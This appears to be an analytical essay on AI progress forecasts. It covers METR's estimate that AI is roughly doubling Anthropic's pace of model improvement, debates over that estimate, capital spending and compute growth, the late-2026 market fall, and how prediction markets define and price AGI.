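On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis but did not pay it.

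METR estimated that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Given the rest of its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. As Bot Mutiny notes, the conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the result.

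In Segreto's count, Anthropic's average interval between flagship releases fell from 55 days in 2025 to 29 in the first half of 2026, a factor of 1.9. The AECI slope rose by about the same factor, from about 15 points a year to about 29, so the average gain per release stayed at about 2.3 points. The periods for the intervals and slopes do not match exactly, but for this one company, shorter intervals seem to have meant almost proportionally faster progress.

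When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the first case, part of the doubling would be a measurement error.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

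Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

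Anthropic's own estimates give METR's figure some support, though they draw on much of the same data. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

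The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic crosses the threshold when its progress runs at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, is less cautious and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

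The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that index scores are a good measure of performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he converts ECI scores into the length of task a model should complete with 80% success. These predicted lengths are 33 times those of the tasks OpenAI's models complete at that rate inside the company. For Google's models, the ratio is 41. Some gap is unsurprising because internal tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. The pace of progress on well-specified tasks could therefore double while the pace on ordinary research work rises much less.

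### A jump or a steeper slope

One objection to METR's estimate is that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which Anthropic went back to its old pace. If the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 when Opus 4.5 came out, a model released in early April should have scored about 5 points above the old trend. Mythos Preview scored about 6 points above it, so its score alone can't show whether the pace rose or there was a single jump.

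Scores from later models can distinguish a single jump from a steeper slope. After a single jump of 6 points, new models should stay about 6 points above the old trend, while on the steeper slope they should be about 12 points above it by the end of October. METR's scores for unreleased Anthropic models kept moving further from the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support the case for a jump with no change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule it out. Adding the latest internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's finding on training compute is also evidence against the burst of compute that Todd had proposed.

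The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways, including with a jump at Mythos Preview. A jump fits the data well only if the slope also becomes about 1.6 times as steep afterwards, or about 1.7 times if the steeper slope begins ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model. Allowing for a jump therefore removes about a third of the extra pace that METR estimated.

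dprkay is less sure about the cause, and suggests that hiring may have contributed, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. The straight lines could also be partly an artefact, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. And the error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

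### Reasoning training that arrived late

A more serious objection is that Anthropic's slope did become steeper, but for a different reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR by looking at each company's best models separately. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. If AI's help had added a second speed-up to the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, at different times. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which had given OpenAI the same gain a year earlier.

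Epoch AI's public scores show Anthropic's progress speeding up. Its top score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July instead, the rate is 18 points a year.

The same scores also pose a problem for nostalgebraist's argument. Anthropic's earlier pace of 13 points a year was already about twice that of non-reasoning models. Much of that gain came in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model, scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months before. Anthropic therefore seems to have got some of the gain from reasoning well before late 2025, which would make the later break a second one. A defender of the argument could reply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used reasoning training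 on a small scale and that the large-scale version came later. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the public data cannot rule this out.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it allows that causes other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. They disagree about what has sustained it, and most of the evidence METR relied on for that question is redacted.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. Gains from reinforcement learning should fade once it takes up a large share of a company's computing power, because the share cannot keep growing. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the faster growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, predicted on these grounds that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. If AI's help with research is the main cause, the faster pace should last and perhaps increase as models improve. It should also appear in parts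 of training that do not involve reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has published some evidence on that last point. It measured how well the base models behind 13 of its releases since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower for better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

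A base model has not yet gone through post-training, so late reasoning training cannot be the direct cause of this break. But the break does not show that AI was the cause, because larger training runs, or training data more like OpenAI's code, would also improve the predictions. The measurement also covers only one company and one kind of text. It weakens the idea that reasoning training accounts for all the recent acceleration in the industry, but it is little evidence of what happened at Anthropic.

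### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra shows that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic gains, so their growth rates add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the original growth, their progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the requirement at roughly 2.5 to 3 times, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

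The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they need for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives labour and compute equal weight. Algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. With the same compute, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so her range for the labour speed-up is 4 to 9.

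METR's uncertainty about the overall pace becomes much larger when it passes through these two steps. The table assumes that algorithms originally contributed half of the growth:

| Pace of overall progress due to AI | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

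The second row corresponds to METR's guess that AI caused 80% of a doubling.

Cotra then raises her estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work. A speed-up of 10 means that every researcher does ten days of work each day, in meetings and reading as well as coding. This is far more than a tenfold increase in staff would achieve, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

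Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her figure. Such reports have been unreliable. When staff reported a speed-up of about 4 times from Mythos Preview in the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he thought a true fourfold speed-up was very unlikely. Todd gives Greenblatt's estimate as about 1.6 times. If staff still exaggerate in the same proportion, the true speed-up is now about 5 times, which is within Cotra's initial range but half her final estimate.

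The result also depends on how much researchers' labour matters compared with computing power, and Anthropic disagreed with Cotra about this. In April it estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold speed-up, about ten times what its staff were reporting. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, this estimate implies that a true 12-fold speed-up would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Cotra's formula, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, gives 2.2 times.

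## What capital investment says about future capability

Investment buys the computing power that researchers need to train models and find better algorithms. Some forecasters therefore use spending to estimate how much computing power companies will buy, when they will be able to use it, and how capable the resulting models will be. Others treat spending as evidence of what companies believe about AI's future value. Spending in 2026 is a good guide to how much computing power there will be in 2028, but a much poorer guide to whether AI will automate software engineering.

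### What the money buys

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power. By adding up company results, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. These four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so their capex is a fair proxy for the industry's. Not all of it pays for AI, though, as about a third of Amazon's spending that quarter was outside its cloud business.

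A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the cost as high as $50 billion. Analysts measure a data centre's computing power in H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and ran the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or about 0.9 million per gigawatt.

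An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If 900,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 3 × 10^27 operations. That is six times the largest publicly known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26. But a company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. If the final training run used only a tenth of these chips, it would be smaller than Grok 4's. A forecaster who knows only the size of a data centre can therefore be wrong about the resulting model's training compute by a factor of ten.

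### How long the money takes to work

The delay between spending and computing power depends on how much a company wants. Epoch AI estimated it for investments of different sizes:

| What the company needs | Size of investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
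| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Installing chips takes up to a few months, training takes weeks or months, and the public release comes some time after that. In total, money spent on chips for an existing building can lead to a new public model in about a year, while money spent on a new gigawatt site takes two and a half to three years. Much of the capital spending in 2026 will therefore affect models released in 2028 and 2029.

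On these figures, each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the delay. Investors also prefer to check the returns from one step of growth before paying for the next, so longer delays mean slower growth. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of computing power in about 2030 if its 2025 growth continued, but only in about 2035 if delays lengthened in this way. The argument is weaker if companies don't wait for the returns. OpenAI has shown little sign of slowing down so far. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

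### Why training compute has outgrown spending

Across the industry, growth in capital spending and in chip performance per dollar is consistent with growth in the computing power sold. Epoch AI reports that the largest firms' capex has grown by about 70% a year, and its *Trends in AI* shows that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5 times a year.

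Training compute for the leading language models has grown twice as fast, at about five times a year since 2020. Longer training runs explain part of the difference. Their length has grown about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. The leading AI companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

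After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year, from a base of about $1 trillion. It thinks this is feasible only if AI is already speeding up economic growth dramatically. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly concludes that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

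Forecasts of a slowdown have failed before. In 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected growth in computing power to slow and advised policymakers to prepare for AI progress to come from other sources, but training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. The growth rate is less certain for the latest models because companies have disclosed little about them since early 2025.

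Customers may pay for some of the future growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at over $40 billion a year and Anthropic's at $65 billion. The combined $105 billion was 3.5 times the figure at the start of the year. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share.

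In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing. Its revenue was well above that, though revenue also has to cover staff and other costs. Revenue may indicate how useful AI already is, and the AI Futures Project uses it to help estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

### Aschenbrenner's count

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that used growth in computing power to forecast when AI research would be automated. He estimated that there were 4.5 to 6 tenfold increases in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, with 3.5 to 4 from training compute and 1 to 2 from better algorithms. He expected another 3 to 6 between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5.

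He translated this count into capability by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He thought a second jump of about the same size, together with the training and tools that turn a chatbot into an agent, could produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he called this "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

His predictions about money and hardware have held up well:

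| Quantity | Aschenbrenner's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2026 | About $500 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion from four companies, though not all for AI |
| Largest computing cluster in 2026 | About 1 million H100 equivalents | 1.5 million |
| AI revenue | $100 billion a year at one large technology company by mid-2026 | $105 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic combined in August |
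| Training compute | Tenfold growth every two years | 25-fold growth in 28 months, from GPT-4 to Grok 4 |
| AI able to do a researcher's work | Plausible by 2027 | Not reached by October 2026 |

He underestimated investment and slightly overestimated revenue, since no single AI company had reached $100 billion by August. He also expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and by the end of 2024 they were beating people with doctorates on difficult science questions. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that AI had not reached the level in his main prediction in October 2026, but that prediction still has a year left.

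Even if he is right about the date, the count will be only part of the reason. Anyone can check how much companies spend, but the gain from algorithms has to be estimated. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates it at about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 37. Over the 45 months from GPT-4 to December 2026, the central estimate adds about 2 tenfold increases, and the ends of the interval add 1.1 and 5.9. Training compute, growing fivefold a year, adds another 2.6. The total is about 4.6, which is ahead of his schedule, but it could be anywhere from 3.7 to 8.5.

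The comparison with schoolchildren is harder still to test. Aschenbrenner had only one earlier jump to learn from, and the count doesn't show that a second jump of the same size would reach the level of a researcher. It could fall short of that level or go well past it. His accurate investment figures are good evidence that he understood the industry's plans, but little evidence of where on the scale automated research lies.

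### What happens if computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower growth in computing power would affect the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete. They start from the observations that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power for research and development (experiments and training combined) also grew at a constant rate.

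The model then makes three assumptions:

- The time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, and computing power is the only thing that limits how many experiments researchers can run. Improvements may become harder to find over time.
- Training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total.

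If the computing power for experiments grows at a steady rate, the second assumption makes the quality of algorithms settle into steady growth too, at a fixed fraction of that rate. Call the fraction r. Effective compute then grows 1 + r times as fast as computing power. Since the time horizon and computing power both grew steadily, the percentage gain in horizon from each 1% of effective compute must have been constant. Call this gain e. The result is

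growth rate of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth rate of computing power

Because e and r are constants, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon does too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r. With these values, ten times as much computing power makes the horizon about eight times as long. Without the better algorithms that the extra experiments produce, the horizon would be less than three times as long.

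The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing costs to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In that projection, growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. The model predicts a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, it predicts that the one-month horizon will arrive seven years later than it would on the old trend.

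The delay is longer at 80% because the horizon at that success rate is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. The same arithmetic applies to any distant milestone. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, a milestone that was n years beyond the start of the slowdown now takes n / f years. The table shows the delay when the slowdown begins at the start of 2028:

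| Date on the old trend | Delay if growth halves | Delay if growth falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | None | None |
| Start of 2029 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Start of 2030 | 2 years | 6 years |
| Start of 2032 | 4 years | 12 years |

A compute slowdown therefore does little to very short timelines and a great deal to medium ones.

The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the horizon rises steadily with training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. One common slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a one-week horizon at 50% success would come seven years late instead of two.

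The forecast also depends on a projection that may be out of date, because OpenAI made it before the 2026 surge in revenue, and a company that earns more than it expected can spend more. A forecaster who uses the model today should keep the formula but update the projection.

### The feedback loop that the model leaves out

Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power is the only limit on algorithmic progress, so their model excludes a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, improves the algorithms, and becomes better at research as a result. They acknowledge this, and their forecast applies only if no such loop develops.

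They also consider the case where researchers' labour matters as well as computing power. If human labour keeps growing at OpenAI's recent rate of 1.6 times a year, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so leaving out human labour makes little difference to the result. AI systems that do research could change this, because a company can increase their number much faster than it can hire people.

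Suppose computing power had been quadrupling every year and its growth rate halves, so that it only doubles. By their estimates, research labour would then have to multiply by about 6.7 each year instead of 1.6 to keep the time horizon on its old trend. Part of this could come from AI making each researcher more productive. Cotra's first estimate of that speed-up at Anthropic was 4 to 9 times. A rise from no speed-up to one of 9 times would make up for the slower growth in computing power for about a year and a half. After that, AI would have to raise researchers' productivity further.

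Whether labour can replace computing power to this extent is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against the objection that researchers, however many there are, would run out of computing power for experiments. If Forethought is right, seven years is an overestimate of the delay, and there may be no delay at all.

But the loop can only offset a slowdown once it has started. If computing power slows in 2028 and AI can already do most research by then, the slowdown may hardly matter. If AI is still well short of that, the model's delays apply until it gets there, and the loop starts later too. Aschenbrenner argued similarly in 2024 that the growth of this decade could not be repeated, so AI would either reach this level soon or take much longer.

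### What spending reveals about belief

Very large investments can make sense even to managers who doubt that AI will automate engineering. Suppose automation would be worth $2 trillion to a company with enough computing power, and that preparing for it costs $200 billion, all wasted if it never happens. The investment breaks even if automation has a 10% chance of happening. If a company that didn't invest would also lose $1 trillion of its existing business to rivals when automation happened, the break-even chance falls to 200 / 3,000, or about 7%. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the $200 billion investment whether the managers think automation is 10% or 90% likely.

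The money would not all be wasted, because computing power has other uses. Google's cloud business more than doubled its revenue in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with a profit margin of 36% (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta was using about half of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

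Executives defend their spending in similar terms. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts how often companies mention superintelligence when they present their results, found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October 2026.

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the investment needs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent 65% of its technical investment that quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. If the four companies' $730 billion splits the same way, and data centres last 20 years on average, these assets lose about $92 billion in value each year. Fitzgerald thinks capex of $1 trillion is likely in 2027, which would add $126 billion a year.

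These two years of spending would therefore cost about $218 billion a year before electricity, staff and interest. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The market has to keep growing quickly for the investment to pay off, but that growth could come from sales of better coding assistants and office software, without AI automating any whole profession.

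Investors can also be wrong together. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares peak investment in several booms as a share of American GDP: 0.5% for electrification, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, 2.2% for railways and 3.6% for AI. Many investors in railways and telecoms lost money because companies built more than customers would pay for at the time, yet both technologies went on to change the economy. Overinvestment can therefore happen even when a technology works, and it mostly means that investors expected revenue too soon.

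The companies' investments are also linked. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and supply most of its computing power, so their capital spending partly reflects Anthropic's plans. Treating Anthropic's forecasts, Amazon's spending and Google's spending as three separate pieces of evidence would count some of the same optimism three times.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

AI-related shares fell sharply in late 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that the PHLX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Another drop on 4 December left the Nasdaq slightly below its level a month earlier.

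Share prices can fall without investors expecting less from the technology. Alphabet's shares lost more than 11% after it published its results on 28 October. One worry was that the company had spent more cash than it earned. Another was that search revenue had grown by only 12%, and some investors feared that AI was replacing search. The second worry is about AI working too well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fear, that cheap open models will destroy the leading companies' profit margins. That could happen while capability keeps rising.

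The fall matters more for the supply of money, because when share prices fall, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. Until recently the largest companies paid for their data centres out of earnings. Over the year to September 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and all but Microsoft spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Alphabet's capex was 121% of the cash from its operations, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of debt.

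Lenders have also become more cautious, but much more so towards some borrowers than others. The usual measure is the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a very safe one. CFi.CN's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026) gives Reuters' figures for the three months to early December. Spreads rose by 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, by 1.78 points for Oracle, and by 5.57 points for specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, whose bonds now yield about 17.5%. Parekh reports that new AI debt worldwide dropped from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, before shares began to fall, though monthly totals can swing widely.

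The four largest companies had not cut their plans by the end of October. Microsoft did lower its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but because deliveries were late. Amazon and Google expected to spend considerably more in 2027. The companies made these statements before the worst of the fall, so the statements are weak evidence of what they will do now. Contracts are better evidence. Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, which it cannot easily abandon.

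Even a large cut would slow the growth of computing power without reversing it, because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. The table assumes that new capacity had been growing 2.5 times a year, that chips improve by 49% a year, and that companies retire no old ones:

| Capex in the next year | New capacity compared with the year before | Growth in total computing power |
|---|---|---|
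| Rises by 70% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Stays flat | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Falls by half | 0.75 times | 1.4 times |

The effect would also be delayed. Companies can cancel chip orders for existing buildings within months, which could affect new models from late 2027, but they would probably finish most sites already under construction. Sites due to start construction in early 2027 would open in 2029, so cancelling them would affect models most in 2029 and 2030.

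A fall in investment would probably affect the leading AI companies later than the rest of the industry. Together they used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they could take over capacity that weaker companies gave up. Anthropic did something similar in spring 2026, when it agreed to rent a whole data centre from its rival xAI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), written before any such fall, studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, companies such as CoreWeave, which also supplies Anthropic, could fail to deliver the capacity they have promised.

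One public sign of a slowdown would be slower growth in the largest data centre's computing power, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued from the 1.5 million H100 equivalents of November 2026, the largest data centre would have about 6 million by January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI's dashboard lists for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. Some company may have a bigger, unannounced site, but the known plans already fell short of the trend before lenders became cautious.

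If the fall in markets halves the growth of computing power from the start of 2029, and the Whitfill model is right, a forecast that the Automated Coder will arrive at the start of 2032 would move to the start of 2035. A forecast of 2028 would not change.

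## Reading prediction markets and forecasting platforms

A share price depends on profits, interest rates and competition, so nobody can infer from the market fall of autumn 2026 when coding will be automated. A prediction-market contract concerns one stated event, which makes its price much easier to read as a forecast. But that event is often not the one the reader cares about, and the price reflects more than traders' beliefs.

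### From price to probability

Most contracts pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely should value the contract at 70 cents, so she expects to gain by buying at 60 cents or selling at 80. Her trades push the price towards 70 cents until she runs out of money or is unwilling to risk more. The resulting price is a rough average of traders' beliefs in which bigger bets count for more. Fortune points out that the mechanics have barely changed since Americans bet on the presidential election of 1916.

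Buyers and sellers usually face slightly different prices. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered a contract on a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. On 4 November 2026, a Yes share cost 68.3 cents and a No share cost 37.3 cents. Since Yes and No together always pay $1, buying No at 37.3 cents amounts to selling Yes at 62.7 cents. Polymarket displayed 65.5%, the midpoint of 62.7 and 68.3. The gap here is small, but when few people are trading, it can be so wide that nobody would trade at the displayed figure.

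Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, so confident traders can bet more and those who are wrong lose money. Manifold uses play money, called mana, and lets anyone write a question. It therefore covers topics that would never attract enough real money, but its traders have less reason to correct a bad price.

On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities or ranges of dates, which the site combines into a median that gives more weight to recent entries. It awards points for accuracy once the answer is known. A forecaster with excellent information has no more influence on the median than one who is guessing, but a wealthy forecaster with a mistaken view can't shift it by spending more money.

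### What counts as AGI

Most of the long-range questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. In mid-December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 11% to 15%. Manifold's traders thought AGI was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

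A 50% chance over ten years is about 6.7% a year if the yearly chance is constant, because 0.933^10 is about 0.5. So traders thought one company announcing AGI was about twice as likely in a given year as Manifold's odds implied for any developer achieving it. Both estimates could be right, because a company can announce AGI without having built anything that would pass a demanding test.

Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, lists two that pay out when a company announces it has AGI, without requiring anyone to test the AI. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the first pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI itself is the source used to settle the contract. The second, described in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, applies to any listed company and any private one that at least two major business news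 outlets have covered. Its rules on wording are stricter. The company must explicitly say it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "near-AGI" don't count.

Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a set of tests. One is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which judges ask the system difficult questions and may send it text, images and audio. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and quotes this requirement. The system must also do well on the MMLU benchmark of academic knowledge, solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt, and show robotic skills.

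A second Metaculus question concerns "weakly general" AI. The required tasks include solving the maths section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. AI companies have little commercial reason to demonstrate the second task, so the question could resolve well after a model is able to do it.

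Manifold's markets use several definitions of AGI. *AGI When?* requires only that a system pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. *Which events will happen before AGI is released* defines AGI as a system that outside customers can use and that scores above 95% on a composite measure of ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 58%.

Expert surveys use further definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, so nobody can score the prediction fairly.

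None of these questions is about when AI will automate software engineering. The closest is the APPS requirement, which covers only writing code. A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone without resolving the Metaculus question if its model had no robotic skills. Readers who want dates for the Automated Coder have to rely on small groups such as the AI Futures Project.

### The latest figures

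The figures below also include one from Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes. In November 2026 it moved its forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

| Event | Kind of figure | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi price | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | Undated |
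| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi price | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | June 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus median | 3 September 2027 | 26 July 2026 |
| General AI | Metaculus median | 8 November 2030 | 26 July 2026 |
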